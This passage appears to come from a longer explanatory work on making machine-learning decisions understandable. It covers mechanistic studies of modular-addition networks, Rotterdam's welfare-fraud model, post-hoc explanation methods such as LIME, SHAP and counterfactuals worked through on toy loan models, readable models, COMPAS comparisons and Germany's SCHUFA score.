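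cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The network then scores every candidate answer by taking the cosine of the gap between the candidate's angle and the summed angle. The right answer has no gap and scores 1. On this circle, however, the neighbouring answers 36 and 38 would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five circles at once, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and its nearest neighbours about −2 each.

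The researchers had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network's weights and internal activity showed regular waves at a few frequencies, and a formula using only the five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. The results of these removals are stronger evidence than the waves alone, because a pattern could be present in a network without affecting its answers.

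Similar networks may use other methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 59 positions and varied how freely the network could use attention, the part of a transformer that controls how it combines information from different inputs. Where attention worked normally, they found the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which they called the Clock. Where they had made attention constant, they found another method, which they called the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, and then determines which slice that point falls in. This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although the sums on the clock are 6 and 12. The network makes up for this by using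 several circles. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the others for later study.

Researchers have since disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single strategy, which resembles an old theorem about remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, so someone can solve a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. The networks do this approximately, with groups of numbers that behave alike. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined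 hundreds of newly trained networks, along with networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same internal pattern in the supposed Clocks as in the Pizzas. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues had defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

A similar correction followed for multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply on such a dial used every frequency, with no simple structure. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) relabelled each number with the exponent that takes 3 to that number on the dial. With the new labels, 496 of the network's 512 units each responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas with the ordinary labels none did. The network was multiplying by adding exponents, much as a slide rule does. Earlier researchers had missed this structure because they had not used the right labels.

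*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes training as a kind of lottery in which frequencies compete within each unit and the starting values determine which one wins. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026), the question of why training arrives at methods of this kind was still not fully answered.

For almost three years, specialists who had every weight and every answer disagreed about how these tiny networks add. Part of their disagreement concerns the level of description, since two programs can carry out the same strategy with different steps. Their progress suggests that a black box can be understood eventually. But the work was slow even for a task whose right answers everyone knew in advance, and nobody has such answers for lending.

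### When the table is enough

Most people affected by a decision would lose little by not knowing the method if they had the complete table. Under model B, a refused applicant with savings and a clean record can look up the row that adds a steady income and see that the bank would then approve her. An auditor can compare any two rows. Neither needs to know whether the bank's computer multiplies J by S or looks up eight stored numbers. In Creel's terms, they have functional transparency and don't need structural transparency.

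The method starts to matter when someone changes the model or the cases it handles. If the bank replaces the yes/no question about savings with a dollar amount, the old table has no rows for the new applicants, and only someone who understands the model can guess how it will treat them. Changes inside a model can cause similar problems. Zhong and colleagues reduced the internal representation of numbers in two networks that had both been perfectly accurate. With three circles left, the Clock network still got everything right, while the Pizza network fell to 91.4%. With one circle left, the Pizza network failed completely on pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. No one could have predicted this difference from the original tables of answers, which were identical. A company that compresses a model to run on cheaper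 hardware would have to test every row again or understand the method well enough to predict which answers will become wrong.

A manager who reads that model B rejects savers without a steady income still has to find out how often these savers repay, because neither the table nor the method shows whether a rule is a good one.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Public agencies often use models for which no complete table is possible. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used one to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking benefit rules. Investigators could check recipients' bank statements or visit their homes. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the model after nearly two years of requests and negotiations with the city.

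The city gave the reporters the names of all 315 variables, a ranking of their importance, the code that built the model and eventually the model file itself. It refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the code of a file of charts, so the reporters' remaining difficulty in understanding the model was not due to secrecy.

The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether she is a woman. The model then adds up the values and scales the result to a risk score between 0 and 1. Anyone can follow a single tree, but one person's score may depend on the answers to as many as 4,500 questions. Even if every variable had only two values, there would be about 7 × 10⁹⁴ possible combinations, and one of the language variables has codes for 265 languages. The reporters acknowledged that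 they could not test every combination.

The reporters ran experiments to learn how the model used its inputs. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be in the high-risk group. Their average score was almost 0.02 higher than the men's, but the gap was only 0.01 in the unaltered data, so other differences between the men and women must have hidden part of the effect. A similar test showed that people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. Age was far ahead of every other variable in the ranking of variables, but the ranking didn't show whether being older raised or lowered a person's score. The tests showed that the model scored younger people as riskier.

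Lighthouse Reports describes the model as "highly non-linear", meaning that parenthood, for example, may affect a man's score very differently from a woman's. Testing one variable at a time can miss such effects, as it does with model B. The reporters therefore also changed several variables together, using profiles based partly on people they had met in Rotterdam. When they gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model put more than five times as many people in the high-risk group as when they gave everyone the opposite characteristics.

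These tests revealed a lot, but they cover only the combinations the reporters thought of trying, so the model could still contain a harmful one that nobody suspected. Some of the altered people may also have been unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them are weak evidence of how it scores real recipients. The reporters found more than 130 dependencies between variables that they had to respect to avoid creating impossible people, such as a childless parent of two.

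An advocate of input control could fairly object that Rotterdam never practised it. The city's list of 315 variables, which included case workers' comments on people's appearance, was neither short nor obviously acceptable. With only ten yes/no features, the reporters could have tested every combination of inputs in about a second. The case therefore counts against the idea that knowing the inputs is enough, but not against the idea that having few of them helps. Rotterdam did try to fix the model through its inputs. It told the reporters that it had changed the selection of variables four times but failed to eliminate the bias, and that it withdrew the model in 2021. It had also written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code.

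More than a hundred other Dutch municipalities used a simpler tool for the same purpose, a spreadsheet with a script called the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard). Reporters who obtained it could reconstruct its calculations directly, as they describe in Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, and they judged the scores to be random and prejudiced. Municipalities had used the scorecard for two decades by then, so even a readable rule may do harm for a long time if outsiders can't see it.

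## Explaining an opaque model after it is built

Several standard methods automatically produce post-hoc explanations. They run a finished model on many real or invented cases and turn the results into something a person can read, such as a ranking of features or a sentence about what would have changed a decision. The reporters in Rotterdam did this by hand when they changed people's recorded sex or age and ran the welfare model again. People who favour these methods accept that a model with known inputs can still be a black box, but they would keep the model and explain it.

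### Reasons to keep the black box

People explain an opaque model after it is built, instead of using one they can follow, mainly because the opaque model can be more accurate. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that a model must be simple for people with limited attention to follow it, and that for some tasks no such model is good enough. A short list of rules can't judge whether a sentence is favourable, because the vocabulary is too large and words change one another's meaning. If the explanation is separate from the model, a bank can use the most accurate model it finds and replace it next year without teaching its staff to read a new kind of rule. It can also explain the same model differently to an engineer and to a borrower. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some decisions may legally or ethically require an exact explanation,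 which these methods don't guarantee.

Most of the methods need only query access, meaning the ability to enter cases and see the outputs, so an auditor can apply them to a vendor's secret model. Input control lets the methods explain a decision in terms of known features, such as income, savings and past defaults in the bank's model.

Explanations can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts kept out of training. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would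 probably have failed on posts from other sources.

The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends after-the-fact explanation by comparing machines with people. When a city council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, not a description of what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli thinks an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it is similarly brief and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance, even if it doesn't describe the computation. One weakness of the comparison is that people settle for a council's stated reasons partly because they can't rerun the vote on 5,000 altered proposals, which is easy to do with software. But requiring an explanation to support predictions is a useful test, and some popular methods fail it on very small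 models.

### Shuffling and averaging

*Permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. The analyst needs the model, a set of cases and their true outcomes. She measures the model's error, shuffles one feature so that each applicant receives some other applicant's value, and measures the error again. If *L* is the error on one case, *y* the true outcome and *x′* the case after shuffling, then

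importance = average of [*L*(*y*, *f*(*x′*)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*))]

In both loan models from the previous section, a clean record (N) adds 20 points. A steady income (J) and savings (S) add 30 each in model A, but in model B they add 60 together and nothing separately. Suppose the eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the bank's current decisions are all correct. Under model A, shuffling any one feature makes 25% of decisions wrong, because the model approves applicants with any two of the three. Under model B, shuffling income or savings also makes 25% wrong, but shuffling the clean record makes none wrong, because it never changes a decision.

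Permutation importance can reveal that a listed feature contributes nothing to a model's accuracy. It doesn't show whether a feature helps or hurts an applicant, as the reporters in Rotterdam found with their ranking. It also describes only the model being tested. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that a feature may be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another, and they propose reporting the full range of its importance across such models.

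A *partial dependence plot* also shows the direction of a feature's effect. The analyst gives every applicant the same value of one feature, keeps their other features unchanged, and averages the scores. She repeats this for each value and plots the averages as a curve. For savings, the average rises by 30 points under both models, from 45 to 75 under model A and from 30 to 60 under model B. Under model B, however, changing savings never changes an individual applicant's score by 30 points.

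Drawing one line per applicant reveals the interaction that averaging hides. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes these lines as individual conditional expectation plots, and the partial dependence curve is their average. Under model A, every line rises by 30. Under model B, half the lines rise by 60 and half are flat, which shows that savings affect the model's output for some applicants and not for others.

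### LIME

A borrower usually wants to know about her own case. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. It makes many variants of the case by switching some of its features off, runs the black box on each variant, and gives more weight to the variants closest to the original. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and reports the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

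*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f*, π weights each variant by its closeness, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of features. With 5,000 variants, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

LIME's result depends on which cases count as close to the one being explained. Suppose an applicant has all three good facts and scores 100 under both models. For model A, LIME returns the true weights of 30, 30 and 20. For model B, a fit that counts all eight combinations equally also gives 30, 30 and 20. A fit that counts only her own file and those that differ from it in one feature gives 60, 60 and 20, because losing either income or savings would lower her score by 60 points. This narrow fit correctly predicts what happens if she loses one of the three. The wide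 fit does not, although it also puts her current score at 85 instead of 100, which is a warning sign. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a weighted sum may not be faithful where the model is strongly non-linear, and suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

They also give an example much like model B. A neural network correctly classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". The two words made the sentence positive only in combination, but the weights look the same as they would if each word were positive on its own.

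For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches and greys some out. Other methods colour individual pixels to make a heatmap. These displays show which areas of the picture affected the output, but often not what about those areas mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a label that no selection of patches could explain.

### Shapley values

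*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the players who caused it. Here the features are the players, and the method divides the difference between an applicant's score and the score of some *baseline*, a reference case for comparison. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. Because the order can matter, she averages over all possible orders. The equivalent formula for feature *i* is

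φᵢ = Σ [ |*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*) ]

The sum runs over every group *T* of the other features, |*T*| is the size of the group, and *n* is the number of features. *v*(*T*) is the score when the features in *T* have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features before *i* are exactly those in *T*.

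Suppose the applicant has all three good facts and the baseline has none of them. The scores are 100 and 20 under both models, so there are 80 points to divide. Model A is easy, because each feature adds the same amount in every order: 30 for income, 30 for savings and 20 for the clean record. Model B gives the following:

| Order of switching | Steady income | Savings | No past default |
|---|---|---|---|
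| J, S, N | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| J, N, S | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| S, J, N | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| S, N, J | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| N, J, S | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| N, S, J | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **20** |

Whichever of income and savings is added later is credited with all 60 points, so each averages 30 points over the six orders. The two models therefore have identical Shapley values for this applicant. If she reads that her savings contributed 30 points, she may well expect that without them she would score 70 and still get the loan. She would be right under model A, but under model B she would score 40 and the bank would refuse her.

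The arithmetic is correct for both models. But the Shapley value of savings averages over situations in which she has some of her other advantages and situations in which she has none, and she is asking about only one of those situations. So for model B the explanation is brief, as Zerilli wants, but a poor guide to what the model will do next.

### Compared with whom, and for which output

A different baseline would have shown that the models differ. If the analyst compares the applicant with someone who has a steady income and a clean record but no savings, savings account for the whole difference, which is 30 points in model A and 60 in model B. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this approach Baseline Shapley. It answers a clear question if the bank states the baseline.

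*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely used version. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and treats an unknown feature by averaging over the values the feature might have. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 60 in model A and 45 in model B. SHAP then gives our applicant 15, 15 and 10 points under model A and 22.5, 22.5 and 10 under model B. These numbers differ, but they still don't reveal the interaction. An additive model with a starting score of −10 and weights of 45, 45 and 20 would have the same average and SHAP values as model B, but losing savings would lower the score by 45 points in that model, compared with 60 in model B.

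Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values, the attributions SHAP uses, if it weights the variants in one particular way. They justified using Shapley values with a theorem that these are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: they add up to the prediction, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a more careful version of the theorem, with a form of symmetry (equal treatment of interchangeable features) as an explicit fourth condition.

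The theorem applies only after someone has decided what *v*(*T*) means. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways of filling in the features outside *T*: drawing their values at random, drawing values that fit the known features, and using a causal model of how the features affect one another. Sundararajan and Najmi found that such choices produce very different attributions, and concluded that the uniqueness result is meaningless as a defence of any one choice.

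The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that attributions for a probability and for the yes/no decision based on it can disagree about which feature matters most, and even about whether a feature helped. The loan models have the same problem. Suppose the output is the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the baseline again has none of the good facts. Each feature then gets one third under model A, while under model B income and savings get one half each and the clean record gets nothing. A bank using model B could truthfully tell the applicant that her clean record earned 20 of her 80 extra points, but that would not tell her that the record had no effect on the decision.

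### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change their situation without having to learn how the model works.

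This kind of explanation does separate models A and B. For the applicant with all three good facts, the smallest change that would have led to a refusal is losing two of the three under model A, and losing either her savings or her steady income under model B. The explanations also differ for the refused applicant with only a clean record, who needs one more good fact under model A and two under model B.

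Other applicants might get the same explanation under either model. Both models refuse someone who has a steady income but no savings and a past default, and both would have approved that person with savings. Model A would also have approved them with a clean record, but the applicant won't learn this unless the bank lists the alternatives. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals for this reason.

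To find one, they reverse the training procedure. Training keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the case. It looks for a new case *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over λ, of: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The target output is *y′*. The squared term is large when the new case misses the target, and *d* is large when the new case is far from the real one, *x*. In practice the computer solves the problem repeatedly with a larger and larger λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the output is close enough to *y′*. They measure distance by

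*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature *k* from its median. A change in a feature that varies a lot between people therefore counts as small. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

The woman in the earlier example had an income of 3, a debt share of 0.4 and one default, which gave her a score of 45, five short of the threshold. She could reach 50 with an income of 3.5 or a debt share of 0.3. If the median absolute deviations are 1 for income and 0.1 for debt share, the weighted distances are 0.5 and 1, so the method would select the income change as her explanation. Without the weighting, the distances would be 0.5 and 0.1, and it would select the debt change. Both explanations are true, and which one she receives depends on the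 distance measure.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an unweighted distance, the search produced impossible students, including some whose race was a fraction or a negative number. When the researchers allowed only the two real codes for race, it produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the weighted distance, the results were sensible. The network would have predicted an average grade for one white student if the student had scored 34 on the exam instead of 39. It would have predicted the same for one Black student if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 and had been white.

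That answer is evidence that the network's output depended on race. The white student's answer didn't mention race, though the same network made both predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature isn't necessarily irrelevant just because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

The method has two practical limits. The experiments used an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, so an outsider who can only query the model would have to search by trial and error. The method also treats features as independent, although a borrower may have to spend her savings to pay off her debts, which would be a bad idea under model B.

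### What each explanation can reveal

| Method | What it can reveal about the rule | What it may leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Whether the model's accuracy depends on a feature | Whether the feature helps or hurts, and whom |
| Partial dependence | The direction and average size of an effect | Effects that differ between applicants |
| LIME | How the output changes near one case | How far from that case the account holds |
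| Shapley values | A division of one output, relative to a baseline, that adds up exactly | Whether features earned their credit separately or together |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change that would alter one outcome | Other changes that would work, and the treatment of other people |

Much of a model's rule stays hidden because an attribution has too few numbers to describe it. A model with three yes/no features has eight scores, one for each combination of feature values, but an attribution gives only three numbers and a baseline, and the gap widens with every added feature. Many different rules therefore produce the same explanation, and a reader who sees one number per feature will naturally assume the rule is additive. An auditor can learn more about the rule by explaining many cases, or by combining methods that fail in different ways, such as Shapley values and counterfactuals.

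### Short lists and unrealistic cases

Limiting a model's inputs makes it easier to explain. An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every group of features, and there are eight groups for three features but about a trillion for forty. Analysts with long lists of features therefore have to rely on samples and approximations.

Correlated features remain a problem even with input control. Suppose that everyone in the bank's past records had either both a steady income and savings or neither. Models A and B give all these people identical scores: 100 or 80 to those with both, and 40 or 20 to those with neither. The records can't show which model is better, and training might produce either one. When an analyst shuffles the savings column, she creates savers without an income and earners without savings. The two models' scores for these people differ by 30 points, so her importance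 figure for savings would depend on how the model happens to score kinds of people who don't appear in the records.

Hooker and Mentch illustrate the same problem with a model that uses sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. They measured the effect in a simulation with ten features whose true weights they knew. When two features were strongly correlated, the shuffling method ranked them above three other features with the same weight in random forests and neural networks. It ranked the features correctly in linear models, because these behave the same way far from their training data as they do near it.

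*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can get. It describes a regression with interactions fitted to a standard set of Boston housing data. For one house, with an actual value of 8.8 on the data's scale and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate. The SHAP calculation involved running the model on improbable combinations of features, and the model predicted values of about −1,000 for some of them. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

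Their remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. This reduced the importance of one zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. But restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds beyond the other features. In one of their test models, two strongly correlated features, each with a weight of 1, have a true importance of 0.033 on this measure, less than the 0.044 of a feature with half their weight. In the example of the bank whose borrowers have either both income and savings or neither, both features would get an importance of zero, although together they account for most of the score.

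Analysts face a similar choice with Shapley values. They can fill in unknown features with values that fit the known ones, which avoids unrealistic cases such as pregnant men, but a feature may then get credit for what it reveals about others. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten available features, and this version of the method gave credit to all seven. If men in a bank's data earn more than women, this version could give credit to sex in a model that never uses it, and an auditor might wrongly report discrimination. Baseline Shapley gives unused features zero credit, but it may require running the model on unrealistic cases.

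Milder correlations may matter too. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, generated artificial data with 50 features, trained four kinds of model and applied permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME and SHAP. They repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the methods ranked the features almost perfectly. With a median correlation of about 0.2, the typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and in some runs it was negative. However, they compared the explanations with the weights used to generate the data, not with what each model had learned. If a model had learned to rely on a correlated stand-in, a correct explanation of it would score badly, so some of the error may come from the models.

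Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated features and explaining the group. In the loan example, income and savings would together get 60 points and the clean record would get 20 under both models, which avoids a misleading split between income and savings. They consider the versions of SHAP that allow for correlation impractical for routine use because these require an estimate of how all the features vary together or a diagram of what causes what. A short list of features also helps here, because someone has to examine the correlation of every pair, and fifty features form 1,225 pairs while three form only three.

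### Where the methods are in use

These methods remain common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI applied some explanation method. Feature importance was the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%, and more than half of firms used at least three methods. The most common model type was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. It usually works on tables of named features, which suit these methods best.

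The mix of systems has since changed. In the same regulators' next survey, published in October 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI made up 17% of reported uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions also changed between the surveys. A system that reads free text has no short list of named features for an explanation method to rank.

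Some firms now doubt that they can explain such systems in this way at all. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said understanding how inputs map to outputs was no longer a workable basis for checking increasingly complex models, and that some wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. These regulated firms have an interest in lighter duties. Their argument is also weaker for a loan model with so few inputs that a bank can test every case.

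## Building a model whose reasoning can be read

A bank does not need a separate explanation if it uses a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wants designers to restrict the form of the rule as well as its inputs whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life.

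Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and the bank could use it instead. If it doesn't match, it is wrong about some applicants, and a given applicant can't tell whether she is one of them. This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME does. It applies less to counterfactuals, which don't imitate the model and can be exactly true of one applicant while leaving out most of the rule.

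Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful features. Many models often predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. This doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin concedes that finding it can take more computation and expertise. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

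### Lists, trees, points and curves

A *rule list* is a chain of if-then statements that the reader follows until one applies. Model B, which approves only people with both a steady income and savings, can be written as a very short one: if the applicant has no savings, refuse; otherwise, if she has no steady income, refuse; otherwise, approve. So an interaction alone doesn't make a model unreadable.

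In a *decision tree*, each answer determines the next question. A tree for Model B needs two questions. Model A approves anyone with at least two of the three good facts, and its tree needs five questions, though no applicant answers more than three. Model A is easier to read as a *point score*, which assigns each fact a whole number of points and adds them up. Giving one point for each good fact and approving anyone with at least two points reproduces all of Model A's decisions.

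A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with curves:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower defaults, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. β₀ is a starting value, and training estimates a separate curve *f* for each feature. In the first loan formula, the curve for income was a straight line. A generalised additive model could instead fit a curve that is steep over the first few thousand dollars and nearly flat after that. With ten features, the reader has ten curves to look at.

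An additive model cannot represent some rules. Suppose a bank wants to approve a loan if either the applicant or her guarantor has both a steady income and savings, but not if one has only the income and the other only the savings. No point score can do this. The applicant's two facts must together reach the threshold *T*, and so must the guarantor's, so all four facts must be worth at least 2*T*. But each mixed pair, made up of one person's income and the other's savings, must fall short of *T*. The two mixed pairs contain the same four facts, so all four must also be worth less than 2*T*, which is a contradiction. Designers can get around this by adding a few terms that each depend on two features, and a reader can view each term as a coloured grid.

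Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The model learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had been treated more intensively and had died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Doctors could see the asthma term and correct it, but the same error might have gone unnoticed in a neural network trained on the same records. Controlling the inputs would not have helped, since asthma is clearly an acceptable factor to consider.

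A *monotonicity constraint* fixes the direction in which a feature can affect the score. The bank might require that a higher income never lower a score, whatever the applicant's other features are. Of the 256 possible decision rules for three yes/no features, only 104 can be written as a points card, but these include all 20 rules that never count a good fact against an applicant. Designers can also impose the constraint on a large ensemble of trees that nobody can read. Applicants then have a guarantee about the direction of the feature's effect, though they still don't know its size. Testing could guarantee the direction only by covering every case.

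### Questions that are harder to answer for a neural network

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) put the seemingly subjective claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks into a form they could prove. They took several questions that a person might ask about one decision and, for models whose features are all yes/no, worked out how fast the computation needed to answer them grows with the size of the model.

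| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of her facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some facts are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

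"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually manage it. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that keeps the work polynomial in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and they are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

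The first row is easy to follow by hand. With a point score, a refused applicant can rank the possible changes to her facts by how many points each would add, then make the largest ones first until she crosses the threshold. With a tree, she can count how many answers leading to each "approve" endpoint differ from hers and pick the endpoint with the fewest differences. Neither method works for a neural network, because the effect of one change may depend on all the others.

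In these results, one question is easier to answer for linear models than for trees, and another is easier for trees. The results also concern the worst case. With twelve yes/no features there are only 4,096 cases, so a computer can answer all three questions by trying every case, even for a neural network. Restricting the form of the rule therefore matters most for computation when there are many features. By this measure, a linear model with 10,000 features counts as interpretable, although no borrower could read it.

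### What readability costs in accuracy

The best-known comparisons involve COMPAS, the American court tool. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years in 65.4% of cases. A simple linear model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right in 66.8%. A more flexible model with seven features did no better, at 65.2%.

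Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues used the same county's records in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (2017). Their algorithm finds the best possible rule list of a given kind and proves that no other is better. Rudin, a co-author, later published one such list that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

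Anyone, including a defendant's lawyer, can quickly find faults in this rule by reading it, without running any tests. It uses the defendant's sex, which many people would not accept in a court. It also predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two priors but not for a 20-year-old woman with three, which is hard to defend.

These studies provide only narrow evidence about accuracy. All the models were right about two thirds of the time, which may be close to the best anyone can do with these records. The studies show that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate here, but it was not a strong model to compare against. Its maker also replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk scale uses six inputs, not the 137 they had mentioned.

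Broader comparisons show similar results, with more exceptions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But black boxes for tabular data have improved too. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), describe TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial datasets. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it clearly outperformed the tree-based methods that had previously performed best.

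A bank can't tell in advance whether a readable model will be less accurate than a black box, so it has to train both and compare them, as Rudin's milder proposal would require. If the black box is one percentage point more accurate, it will make 10,000 more correct decisions per million applications, and the bank has to judge whether those are worth more than a rule its customers can read. For photographs and free text, a points card on the raw input isn't a serious option.

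### Germany's twelve criteria

A recent and much larger example comes from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all of the country's adults, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations. Banks, phone companies and online shops ask SCHUFA for a score before they sign a contract. After a ruling by the EU's highest court, SCHUFA introduced a simplified score on March 17, 2026, partly to answer critics who had long called the bureau a black box.

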